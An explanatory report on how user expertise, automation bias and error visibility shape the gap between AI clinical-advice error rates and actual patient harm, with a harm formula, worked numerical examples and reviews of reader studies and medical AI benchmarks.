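# User expertise and the gap between AI error rates and harm rates

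## From a wrong output to a harmed person: terms and arithmetic

Doctors and nurses now use artificial intelligence systems as clinical decision support, meaning software that gives advice about diagnosis, tests or treatment. People with no medical training ask the same kind of system about their own health or a relative's. Developers and researchers usually judge these systems by the share of test questions they answer wrongly. That share matters, but it doesn't measure how many people are harmed, because a wrong answer hurts someone only if someone acts on it. Whether anyone does depends on who reads the answer, how it appears on the screen and how much the reader trusts the tool.

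In a hypothetical case, a man with diabetes who takes insulin is sweating and shaky. The system treats these as signs of high blood sugar and recommends an extra dose. This is dangerously wrong, because in someone on insulin these symptoms suggest that blood sugar is already too low. If the answer goes to a diabetes specialist, she recognizes the symptoms, confirms low blood sugar with a finger-prick test, and gives him sugar. The error delays her by a minute. If the man is at home and gets the same answer after typing in the symptoms himself, he has no particular reason to doubt it. He injects the extra insulin, his blood sugar falls further, and he loses consciousness.

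### The terms

The insulin advice is an output error, meaning that it is wrong when judged by itself, regardless of who uses it. The *output error rate*, e, is the share of a system's outputs that are wrong in this sense, and a set of test questions measures it. *Potential harm* is the harm experts judge an output could cause if someone followed it as it stands, so it was also the same in the clinic and in the kitchen. Only the *realized harm*, the injury or loss that actually happened to a person, differed. Potential harm is easily mistaken for realized harm. When physicians rate a batch of answers as "could cause serious injury", their ratings don't show whether any patient was injured.

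The *catch rate*, c, separates the two endings. It is the share of wrong outputs that a user does not act on, because the user either notices the mistake or corrects for it without noticing. For example, a nurse who routinely checks blood sugar before every dose would have stopped this error without suspecting the software.

An *error of commission* is a wrong action that the system recommends, or that a user takes by following it. An *error of omission* is a needed action that the system leaves out, or that a user misses because the system did not prompt it. The extra insulin is an error of commission. If the reply had recommended rest and water without mentioning a blood sugar check, that would have been an error of omission. Omissions are easy to undercount. If a monitoring system fails to raise an alarm when it should, an evaluator who counts only alarms will miss the error, so the denominator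 of e must also include the cases where the system stayed silent.

### Automation bias

People often fail to catch errors that they have both the knowledge and the instruments to catch. Psychologists studying airline cockpits in the 1990s called this *automation bias*. Flight computers had taken over work such as calculating routes and diagnosing malfunctions. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly scenarios in which they could make errors by relying on the automation when it failed. They used the term for errors that arise when people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", that is, when people rely on automated advice instead of checking for themselves, even if other evidence contradicts the advice.

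*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on the work with Mosier, directly compares students with and without an automated aid. In the experiment, 80 undergraduates at a simple flight simulator had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced events and gave instructions. The experimenters warned this half that the aid could fail but the gauges could not. The aid failed to announce six events, and on six other occasions it gave an instruction that conflicted with the gauges or the map.

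Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of the events on which the aid was silent, compared with 65% for students with it. (The report also puts the aided group's average at 2.44 misses out of six, which would mean 59% at best, but the gap is wide on either figure.) The aided students did worse when the aid gave a wrong instruction than when it was silent. They followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions on average, a catch rate of about 35%, even though accurate instruments were on the same screen. These were undergraduates earning course credit, so nobody should apply the 35% to a hospital. The experiment still shows that the aid itself lowered vigilance, because the unaided group faced the same events and missed almost none.

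Medical researchers have adopted these definitions nearly unchanged. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI estimate beside the image. They measured how often experts gave up a correct first judgment to follow wrong advice, and found a rate of about 7%. This rate can differ greatly from 1 − c because it leaves out cases in which the expert was wrong at first and also followed wrong advice.

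Automation bias is not the only reason for a low catch rate. The man in the kitchen missed the error because he didn't know there was anything to check, not because he neglected a check he knew how to make.

### The formula

The expected number of injuries per output, H, is then

H = e(1 − c)s + (1 − e)m·s′

The first term covers the wrong outputs. A fraction e of all outputs is wrong, and users act on a fraction 1 − c of those. Acting on a wrong output causes injury with probability s. It doesn't always do so, because the wrong dose may be too small to matter or the patient may be robust. The second term covers the right outputs, a fraction 1 − e of the total. Users misread or misapply a fraction m of them, and such a mistake causes injury with probability s′. The values of s and s′ need not be equal, because the mistakes people make in reading good advice differ in kind from the mistakes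 in bad advice.

| Symbol | Meaning | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| e | share of outputs that are wrong | the system, for a given set of questions |
| c | share of wrong outputs the user does not act on | the user's knowledge, time and trust; the way the advice appears |
| s | chance that an error acted on causes injury | the kind of error, the patient's condition, later safeguards |
| m | share of right outputs the user misreads or misapplies | the user; the wording of the advice |
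| s′ | chance that this causes injury | the kind of mistake, the patient's condition, later safeguards |

Only e is a property of the system alone. Every other term in the formula involves a person, a setting or a patient, so no amount of testing on question sets will yield H. A pharmacist who stops a bad prescription can be counted in c or s, whichever is more convenient, but not in both.

An invented example, with round numbers, shows how much the other factors can do. A system answers 1,000 questions and 50 of the answers are wrong, so e is 0.05. Experts act on 20% of the wrong answers and novices on 80%. A tenth of the errors acted on cause injury. Leaving the second term at zero for the moment:

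- experts: 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1 injury
- novices: 50 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 4 injuries

Both groups ask the same system the same questions, but the novices suffer four times as many injuries as the experts. If the developer halves the error rate, the novices' injuries fall to 2, still twice as many as the experts had before the change.

The example simplifies by holding s fixed across the two groups. Experts presumably catch the glaring errors first. If those are also the most serious, the errors an expert misses are milder than average and the true ratio is higher than four to one. If the subtle errors are the most serious, the ratio is lower. The gap in catch rates is also an assumption. Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathologists relied less on the system, but their result doesn't imply these particular percentages.

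Because of the second term, the harm rate H can exceed the error rate e. Another invented system gives only 10 wrong answers in 1,000. If novices misapply one in five of the 990 right answers, they make 198 mistakes, and if a tenth of these cause injury, about 20 people come to harm, twice the number of wrong answers. Even with a perfect system, H = m·s′. In the earlier example, novices would need to misapply only about 40 of the 950 right answers to double their injuries from 4 to 8. Only experiments with people without medical training can show how large m is for them.

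Device engineers call this second path *use error*. *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971* (van Vroonhoven, 2022) follows the usability standard in defining it as an action, or a failure to act, that leads to a different result from the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. The definition excludes device malfunctions. In a use error, a patient can get the wrong dose even though the machine worked exactly as designed.

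### Harm with the tool and harm without it

H alone is not evidence for or against a tool, because people are also harmed without software. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, cites estimates of a 5.08% diagnostic error rate in outpatient care, affecting about 12 million American adults a year, and of some 795,000 deaths and permanent disabilities a year in the United States from diagnostic error in general. The 5.08% is not directly comparable to an e of 5%, because it counts errors that reached patients, while e counts outputs that nobody has yet acted on.

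In the first invented example, suppose the 1 injury among the experts' patients and the 4 among the novices are all the injuries that occur with the tool in use. Suppose also that without the tool, the same 1,000 questions would have led to an average of 0.5 injuries among the experts' patients and 6 among the novices. By H alone, the tool is four times as dangerous for novices. But compared with having no tool, it prevents two injuries among the novices and adds half an injury among the experts' patients, on average, which reverses the ranking.

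For such a comparison to be fair, both counts must include every injury over the same cases. That includes injuries that occur when a user ignores a right answer and makes a mistake unaided, which the formula leaves out. A user who ignores every answer has a perfect catch rate but gets no benefit from the system. The baseline must also be what the user would have done without the system. The man in the kitchen might have called his sister or done nothing, but he had no specialist to consult.

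The students in Skitka's experiment showed the same two effects in real data. Those with the aid did far worse than those without it on the six events it missed, but they responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall, averaging 88.67 against 83.68. An evaluator would have had to check both the failures and the totals to notice the new kind of mistake without withdrawing a useful aid. Sánchez's review of trials with physicians similarly concludes that a model's accuracy does not establish a benefit, and that researchers should measure clinicians' performance directly, with and without assistance.

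### Older fields that count the steps separately

The same arithmetic applies outside AI. *Relationship between medication errors and adverse drug events (1995)* followed 379 consecutive admissions to three medical units of a Boston hospital, where staff wrote 10,070 medication orders. The researchers found 530 errors, or 5.3 per 100 orders. Five of the 530 injured a patient, so the error rate was about a hundred times the harm rate. Another 35 incidents could have caused injury but did not.

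*Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events* (Leape, Bates and colleagues, 1995) also counted the errors that staff caught. Over six months, on 11 units of two hospitals, the study identified 334 errors that had injured a patient or could have. Staff intercepted 91 of them. Another 156 got through but, by chance, did no harm, and 87 contributed to an injury. So c, the share of errors caught, was 91 out of 334, or 27%, and s, the share of uncaught errors that contributed to an injury, was 87 out of 243, or 36%.

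The chance of stopping an error depended on where in the process it occurred. Staff, mostly nurses, stopped 48% of the errors physicians made in ordering drugs. Only 2% of the errors made in giving drugs to patients were stopped. (A companion paper on the same units, *Incidence of adverse drug events and potential adverse drug events (1995)*, reports 48% and zero.) Several people see an order before it reaches the patient, but nobody is left to check once the drug has been given. A patient who acts at home on a system's advice also has nobody left to check, however much he knows about medicine.

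The two values of s here, 0.9% and 36%, come from teams that counted different things. Leape and colleagues included only errors that could cause injury. The earlier count included every slip, and more than half of its errors involved a missing dose. A later study of Japanese psychiatric wards, *The epidemiology of adverse drug events and medication errors among psychiatric inpatients*, found that 166 of 398 errors (42%) had caused injury, and classed only 46 as being of a kind that could not cause harm. Some of the difference from Boston may reflect real differences between the wards, but much of it probably reflects what each team defined as an error. To estimate H, e and s must therefore use the same definition. If e counts every trivial fault and s comes from a study of grave ones, the estimate will be many times too high.

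Medical device makers do similar arithmetic before a product reaches anyone. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of these devices, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Van Vroonhoven explains that a manufacturer may split the probability into two factors, P = P1 × P2, where P1 is the chance that a hazardous situation arises and P2 is the chance that it leads to harm. The official guidance, in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (2023), states that the probability of a fault is not the probability of harm, and that hazardous situations can arise without a fault.

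The guidance also traces a wrong blood-sugar result along two paths similar to those in the invented case. With a laboratory analyzer, there are eight steps from the initial fault to the injured patient, and P1 ends and P2 begins when the clinician receives the wrong result. Device experts estimate what happens before that point, and medical experts estimate what happens after it, including how likely the clinician is to believe the result. With a home meter, there are six steps and no clinician, and the hazardous situation begins only once the patient has made a wrong decision based on the false reading.

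So the user's catch rate sits inside P2 in the hospital and inside P1 at home. An analyst who borrows P1 from a manufacturer's file and uses it as e will be about right for the analyzer. With the home meter, the same analyst will count the patient's own checking twice. (The guidance in fact sees no practical advantage in splitting the home case at all.)

It also has a rule for cases where one factor has been measured and another is unknown, which is the position most evaluators of AI advice are in. The rule is to assume, as a precaution, that the unknown probability is 1. In the first invented example, an evaluator who knows nothing about c would assume that users act on every wrong answer and get 50 × 0.1 = 5 injuries per 1,000 questions, a usable upper bound not far above the novices' 4. If m is unknown, assuming that users misapply every right answer, and that a tenth of these mistakes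 again cause injury, gives 950 × 0.1 = 95, which is too high to be useful. An evaluator can therefore make a first estimate without measuring the catch rate, but needs at least a rough measurement of how often users misapply right answers.

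## Grade errors by how much harm they could do and how visible they are

The invented examples so far gave every wrong answer the same chance of getting past the user and the same chance of causing injury. Real errors differ widely in both respects, so the number of errors is a poor guide to the number of injuries.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested how well chatbots judge urgency in 112 written psychiatric cases. For each case, the chatbot chose one of four levels: routine care, assessment within a week, assessment within 24 to 48 hours, or immediate assessment. The 15 chatbots chose the wrong level in 786 trials, nearly half of the total. In 763 of those trials, they recommended faster care than the case required. In the other 23, they recommended assessment within 24 to 48 hours for emergencies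 that required it immediately.

A needless appointment wastes time and money and may frighten someone. A person in a psychiatric emergency may not survive a two-day wait. Suppose making the chatbots less cautious removed 100 needless alarms but added 20 missed emergencies. Total errors would fall from 786 to 706, but missed emergencies would nearly double, from 23 to 43.

### Severity and visibility

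An evaluator can avoid this trap by giving each error two grades. *Severity* is how much harm could result if someone followed the output as it stands. *Visibility* is how easily a given user could notice that something is wrong.

In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) use both ideas to screen AI products before anyone builds them. They reviewed 774 AI applications and used the results to chart pairs of risk factors. One chart plots the severity of errors against their frequency, and another plots how easy errors are to detect against the effort of fixing them. Errors are easy to detect when spotting them takes no special knowledge, as with a spelling mistake in a word processor, and hard when it takes expertise, investigation or time. One of their high-risk examples is a legal motion drafted with ChatGPT. Invented citations look just like real ones, so the lawyer has to check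 every citation, which uses up the time the tool saved.

Saxena and colleagues grade whole products. To estimate harm, an evaluator has to grade individual errors, and has to grade visibility again for each group of users, because the knowledge that exposes an error belongs to the reader. Some invented errors show how far the grades can diverge:

| Error | Severity if followed | Visibility to a pharmacist | Visibility to the patient |
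|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the usual dose of a blood thinner | severe | high | low |
| A plan that assumes the patient still takes a drug he stopped last year | moderate | low | high |
| A treatment backed by a trial that in fact found no benefit | moderate | low, unless she opens the trial | low |
| A misspelled but recognizable drug name | mild | high | moderate |

The patient has the advantage in the second row because he knows what he takes. The first and third rows resemble real errors. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) reports that errors by OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, included a dangerously high drug dose and misreadings of research.

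The severity and visibility grades are not terms in the formula for H. Severity is how bad an injury could be, while s is the chance that one occurs. For example, advice to ignore a chest pain that is almost certainly a pulled muscle has a severe worst outcome but a low s. Visibility is a guide to c, but measuring c as a percentage requires an experiment with real users.

### How NOHARM grades severity

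*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026) presents a medical benchmark built around severity grades. The researchers made 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties, from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice about a patient. They altered details so that nobody could recognize the patients. Each case also has ten variants with changes that specialists judged irrelevant to the right advice, such as an added past illness, which brings the total to 1,100 tasks.

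The researchers then needed a list of things a doctor might plausibly do in each case, both good and bad. They had eight language models propose actions and merged the duplicates, which left 4,249. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated every action on a scale from 1 to 9, giving 12,747 ratings. The scale covers both kinds of error:

| Rating of the action | What counts as an error | Potential harm |
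|---|---|---|
| 9, 8, 7 | leaving it out | severe, moderate, mild |
| 4 to 6 | nothing, because its value is uncertain | no grade |
| 3, 2, 1 | recommending it | mild, moderate, severe |

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe; otherwise, its grade drops one tier. This prevents a single rater from making an error count as severe, but it also lowers the number of severe errors. If each of three raters independently recognized a truly severe error four times out of five, all three would agree on only 51% of such errors. Wu and colleagues report 95.5% agreement on appropriate and inappropriate actions, but they treat ratings of 7, 8 and 9 for the same action as agreement, even though these run from mild to severe, so the figure doesn't show that the raters agreed on how much harm a mistake could cause.

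In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma has had a serious reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, and wants to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 recommended canceling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended going ahead with a slower infusion, drugs to dampen a reaction, and checks of her vital signs every 15 minutes. Guidance calls for stopping the drug after a reaction this serious, but a reader who didn't know that could easily take the second plan for careful medicine because it includes so many precautions.

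Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across systems, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. An adviser who recommended nothing would have made a severe error in 37% of cases.

These are rates of potential harm, and the researchers warn against reading them as rates of real clinical events. The unanimity rule lowers them, while the automated grader raises them because it often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Doing nothing is also a weak baseline, since the doctor who wrote to the specialist would have done something. The benchmark's overall score weights mild, moderate and severe errors 1, 8 and 24. The researchers chose these weights because they gave stable rankings of the systems,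 so a weight of 24 doesn't mean that a severe error does 24 times the harm of a mild one.

### Why omissions are hard to see

Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Some reflect the grader's strictness, and many involved counseling or follow-up, which a model may not have treated as part of the question. The result still matters for the catch rate, because omissions are harder for a reader to notice.

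A wrong dose appears on the screen, where a doubtful reader can check it. If the answer leaves out a necessary blood test, nothing in the text shows the omission. As Wu and colleagues write, "a trusted answer that is incomplete looks identical to one that is comprehensive". A reader can notice the omission only if she already knows what a complete answer would contain, and someone who consults the system because she doesn't know what to do lacks that knowledge.

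Skitka's flight simulator experiment seems to suggest the opposite. The students with an aid responded correctly to most of the events it failed to announce, but followed most of its wrong instructions. They could notice the omissions because they could still see a gauge's needle move into the red zone when the aid was silent. A user's chance of catching an omission therefore depends largely on whether something other than the output would reveal it, such as a gauge, a checklist, a colleague or the user's own routine checks.

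A second opinion, from a person or another model, can supply the missing list. When Wu and colleagues had one model review another's plan, the results scored 2.6 percentage points higher than when a model reviewed its own. Adding reviewers did not always help, and the gains depended on a strong model doing the final review.

### What physicians did with the advice

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized study of 101 board-certified US generalist physicians. Each wrote management plans for six of the cases: two with conventional resources such as internet search, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked, including AI. The automated grader scored all 606 plans.

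Physicians wrote modestly better plans in both conditions that allowed AI, but they still scored below the leading models working alone. Many made little use of the assistant. Those who used it sent an average of 1.8 messages per case and left many of its appropriate recommendations out of their plans. If they had added every recommendation the assistant gave them, their plans would have outscored both what they wrote and the assistant's advice alone.

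So the physicians' plans also contained good actions that the assistant had omitted. Each of these counts toward c, because the physician corrected an error in the output. H leaves out the recommendations they discarded, because those were right answers that the physicians ignored. An evaluator who looked only for wrong advice that physicians had accepted would miss this loss. Telling physicians to accept every recommendation would have raised the average score on these cases, but it would also let through all the wrong ones, including the rare dangerous one. The study scored written plans, so it can't show how many patients would have been better off.

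### An emergency rate that rests on four cases

In February 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for the public. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai wrote 60 cases, ranging from minor complaints to emergencies, and three physicians used professional guidelines to decide how urgent each one was. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the team presented each case under 16 conditions, varying details such as the patient's race or whether someone played down the symptoms, for a total of 960 exchanges. In more than half of the emergencies, the service recommended less urgent care than the physicians had judged necessary. In one asthma case, it identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting.

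Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, used the released data to trace the exact figure, 51.6%, to 33 under-triaged answers out of 64. These answers came from the four cases, out of 60, in which immediate emergency care was the only correct answer. Two described an asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The asthma cases accounted for 28 of the 33 failures, so the service under-triaged 88% of the asthma versions and 16% of the ketoacidosis versions.

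The severity of the asthma errors is in dispute. In one case, the patient could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler, and the physician who audited the answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think emergency care was the only defensible advice.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also gave the four cases to six other models and varied the format. With the original instructions, which required a choice from A to D, the models under-triaged 17% of the time. When the cases were reworded as a patient might put them and the models could answer in prose, the rate was 50%. With the same rewording but a one-letter answer, it was 21%. The models produced new answers for each format, so the experiment can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how it was scored.

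All the prose answers that counted as failures recommended same-day care. Many added a condition, such as going to the emergency department if a ketone test is high. The scoring put this advice in the same class as seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, but a severity grade would separate the two. The grader would also have to consider the user, because a conditional instruction protects only someone who does the check and reads the result correctly.

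The Mount Sinai team measured the system's outputs, not what users did with them. Someone who has had asthma for years may recognize a worsening attack and go to the hospital regardless of the advice, but someone having a first attack may have no experience to weigh against the advice, and might have gone if he hadn't asked. An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study design doesn't reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold. That objection is also about outputs, so making the conversations more realistic would still not measure what users decided. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, argues that the real test of such tools for patients is how they perform in real-world triage.

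### Why averages mislead

An average over unlike errors can also distort the estimate of injuries. In another invented example, a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 answers. Forty are obvious to its users and ten are subtle:

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Share that users follow | 10% | 80% | 24% on average |
| Chance of injury if followed | 5% | 50% | 14% on average |
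| Injuries | 40 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.2 | 10 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 4 | 4.2 |

Multiplying the averages gives 50 × 0.24 × 0.14 = 1.7 injuries, less than half the true total. This is too low because the 14% is an average over all 50 errors, as if users were equally likely to follow any of them. They follow four obvious errors and eight subtle ones, so most of the errors they act on come from the dangerous group. Of the 12 errors they follow, 4.2 cause injury, or 35%. Using 35% instead of 14% gives the correct total.

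The s in the formula for H is this 35%, because it is the chance of injury from an error that someone has acted on. A panel that rates every wrong output, without knowing which ones users would follow, will arrive at something like the 14%. The safer method is to sort the errors into classes, estimate e, c and s within each class, and add up the results:

e₁(1 − c₁)s₁ + e₂(1 − c₂)s₂ + …

Using averages can also overestimate harm. If the obvious errors had a 50% chance of injury and the subtle ones had a 5% chance, the true total would be 2.4 injuries, but the averages would give 4.9.

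Sorting also helps a developer decide what to fix. Removing all 40 obvious errors would cut the error rate by 80% but injuries by about 5%, whereas removing five of the subtle ones would cut injuries by nearly half and the error rate by only 10%.

Errors have to be reclassified for each group of users. Suppose specialists find eight of the ten subtle errors obvious and follow those only 10% of the time. Those eight would then cause 0.4 injuries, the two that remain subtle would cause 0.8, and the original 40 would still cause 0.2. The total falls from 4.2 to 1.4, although the system and its 50 errors are the same.

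An evaluator with no measured catch rates can still use the classes. The first total rises only from 4.2 to 5.2 if the evaluator assumes that users follow every subtle error, and to 7 if they follow every error of either kind. In this example, the estimate depends much more on how many subtle errors there are and how often they cause injury than on the exact share that users follow.

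## Measure how often users act on wrong outputs

Assuming that users follow every wrong answer gives an upper limit on harm. To estimate actual harm, an evaluator has to show wrong answers to people like the intended users and count how often they act on them. The usual experiment is a *reader study*, named after radiologists "reading" scans, in which people judge the same cases with and without advice, some of it wrong.

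### Choosing the errors

The evaluator can use the errors the system makes on its own or plant some. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes an experiment in which doctors received GPT-4's advice unchanged, including its mistakes and fabrications. Using real errors is realistic, but a good system makes few of them to study. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists read 658 lung cases twice, four weeks apart, once with an AI's prediction and once without. The prediction was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. Since all eight read every case, those 120 readings come from about 15 wrong predictions.

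Researchers can make up for a shortage of real errors by planting them. In the mammography study that Sánchez reviews, the supposed AI was right on the first ten cases, to establish its credibility, and wrong on 12 of the next 40. But the researcher then chooses which cases contain errors, and real errors don't occur at random. Guo's pathologists, working alone, misread about 17% of all cases but were wrong on at least 68% of the readings where the AI was wrong, presumably because the same slides were hard for everyone. An error planted in an easy case can mislead a reader who would otherwise have been right, which a real error seldom does, though the planted error may also be easier to spot.

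A reasonable compromise is to run the system on several thousand cases, keep its real mistakes, and include more of them in the study than a random sample would contain. The evaluator can then choose mistakes from each class of severity and visibility.

### Choosing the comparisons

Each case should appear in three versions: with no advice, with right advice and with wrong advice. The no-advice version shows what users would have done without the system. The right-advice version shows how often they reject or misapply good answers, which also gives a figure for m. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) only compared having GPT-4 with not having it. A trial of that kind measures the net effect of good and bad answers and can't isolate the effect of the bad ones.

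The versions also have to rotate among readers, because cases differ so much in difficulty. Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022), in *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners’ referral question*, gave Dutch medical interns six referral letters, each with no suggested diagnosis, a correct one or an incorrect one. Without a suggestion, all 12 interns who saw the heart failure case diagnosed it correctly, but only 2 of 12 recognized a twisted ovary. If every intern had received the wrong suggestion on the ovary case and none had on the heart case, wrong suggestions would have appeared to cause many errors even if they had no effect.

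If users record an answer before they see the AI's advice, the researcher can see exactly who changed a right answer to a wrong one. But writing down an answer also makes people think about it. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, physicians who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own judgment deferred to it more. So if the product shows its advice immediately, a study that makes users answer first will probably overstate the catch rate.

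Guo and colleagues avoided this by having each pathologist read the case in two separate sessions. This adds noise, since people don't always give the same answer twice. In 32 readings, a pathologist who had been right alone was wrong with the AI, but the pathologist had adopted a wrong prediction in only 12 of these. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) uses a simpler design that gives clinicians three cases without AI and then six with it. Because the unaided cases always come first, the effects of practice and tiredness are mixed with the effect of the advice.

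### How many cases and readers

What limits precision is usually the number of different wrong outputs, not the number of readings. Readers tend to react alike to the same error, so each additional reader adds less information than the last. A standard correction divides the number of readings, n, to give an effective number:

n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of readers per error, and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their reactions are. For Guo's 120 readings, with k = 8 and an assumed ρ of 0.5, the effective number of readings is about 27. This increases the margin of error on the share of wrong predictions that pathologists followed from about 7 percentage points to 16. Having ten times as many pathologists read the same 15 errors would raise the effective number only to about 30. Finding 100 different errors at a natural rate of 2.3% would take about 4,300 cases, so most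 researchers plant errors instead.

The results of a trial also depend on whether it randomizes advice by user or by case. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, point out that habits carry over from one case to the next. In their model of growing automation bias, a user who sees advice on a random half of cases develops a habit of agreeing with it that is, in the long run, only half as strong as with constant use. If constant use would raise agreement by 20 percentage points, a trial that randomizes by case would show a rise of 10 and overstate the catch rate by 10 points.

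Giving people the tool, or taking it away, at staggered dates removes this bias but needs more participants. In one set of simulations, the staggered design estimated the tool's overall effect better only with more than about 175 decision-makers when the habit was strong, and more than about 3,700 when it was weak. Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of 274 published trials had dealt with changing behavior at all.

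### The measures and their denominators

Researchers report several different rates under the name of automation bias, and the same data can make any of them look large or small.

| Measure | Count | Divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Right judgments changed to wrong | users who were right alone and then adopted the wrong advice | wrong outputs shown to users who were right alone |
| Wrong advice followed | final decisions that match the wrong advice | all wrong outputs shown |
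| Problems missed in silence | problems the user missed | all problems for which the system gave no alert |
| Right advice rejected | right outputs the user did not act on | all right outputs shown |

The second row gives 1 − c for wrong advice, and the third row gives it for missing advice. An evaluator should keep these values separate and weight each by how often the system makes that kind of error. The last row is for comparing use of the tool with having no tool.

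In Guo and colleagues' data, the final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong prediction in 93 of the 120 readings where the AI was wrong (77.5%). In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had already been wrong without the AI. In the other 12, the pathologist changed a right judgment to a wrong one. Those 12 are 0.2% of all assisted readings and 10% of the readings with a wrong prediction. They are also at least 31% of the readings in which the AI was wrong and the pathologist had been right alone, because there were at most 39 such readings.

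The right value for H is 77.5%, because a patient is exposed to the wrong diagnosis whether or not the pathologist would have made it anyway. Only the 12 count as harm added by the tool, since the 81 are just missed chances to help.

### Electronic prescribing: Lyell and colleagues

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues tested all three versions in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017). They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine invented patients on simulated hospital software. Each patient's list contained one clearly unsafe prescription. A pharmacist rated one of the nine errors potentially lethal, five serious and three significant.

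In three of the scenarios, the software checked nothing, and the students knew this. In another three, it warned them about the unsafe prescription. In the rest, it failed to flag the unsafe prescription and wrongly flagged a safe one. Students could open a standard drug reference at any time.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios analyzed | 324 | 338 | 356 |
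| Unsafe prescription missed | 159 (49%) | 28 (8%) | 277 (78%) |
| Safe drug left out | 24 (7%) | 18 (5%) | 229 (64%) |
| All prescribing errors | 320 | 132 | 597 |

(Leaving out a safe drug because of a false alarm is an error of commission, even though the patient ends up without something, because the student followed a wrong instruction.)

The study's best-known results are that correct alerts cut errors by 58.8% (from 320 to 132 in the bottom row) and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6% (from 320 to 597). *ChatGPT in Medical Education* misreports these relative changes as error rates, giving the software an "error rate" of 58.8% when it was accurate. The bottom row also includes several hundred slips, mostly copying mistakes, that were not part of the experiment's design. The columns cover unequal numbers of scenarios because the researchers dropped those in which a planned interruption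 never occurred. Per scenario, errors fell by 60% with correct alerts and rose by 70% with incorrect ones.

The middle rows are more useful for estimating harm. The two catch rates are the 22% of unsafe prescriptions that students caught when the software wrongly gave no alert and the 36% of false alarms that they resisted. Students working without the software caught only 51% of the unsafe prescriptions, so relying on it accounts for a loss of 29 percentage points. More than half of the errors students would have caught alone got past them because they expected an alert.

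The same figures show how inaccurate the software could be and still help. A correct alert reduced misses by 41 percentage points, and a wrongly absent one increased them by 29. If students kept responding to the software in the same way, it would have to miss about 59% of unsafe prescriptions before they missed more with it than without it. This calculation excludes false alarms, which led students to leave out a safe drug 57 percentage points more often than they did with no alerts.

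Students also overrode 8% of the correct alerts, often explaining that the drug treated the patient's condition or that the dose was the patient's usual one. Longer medication lists and interruptions made no clear difference to automation bias. Lyell and colleagues suspect that the longer lists did not make the task hard enough, because students working without alerts missed about as many errors on short lists as on long ones.

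### Chatbot advice: Qazi and colleagues

Qazi and colleagues ran the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 practicing physicians had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

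The physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), so flawed advice evidently lowered scores despite the physicians' twenty hours of training.

Their catch rate is harder to determine. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), the score gives points for plausible diagnoses, evidence on both sides and sensible next steps. A physician could lose points without adopting the planted error, or adopt it and still keep some. The share of correct first-choice diagnoses is a closer measure. It was 90.5% with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

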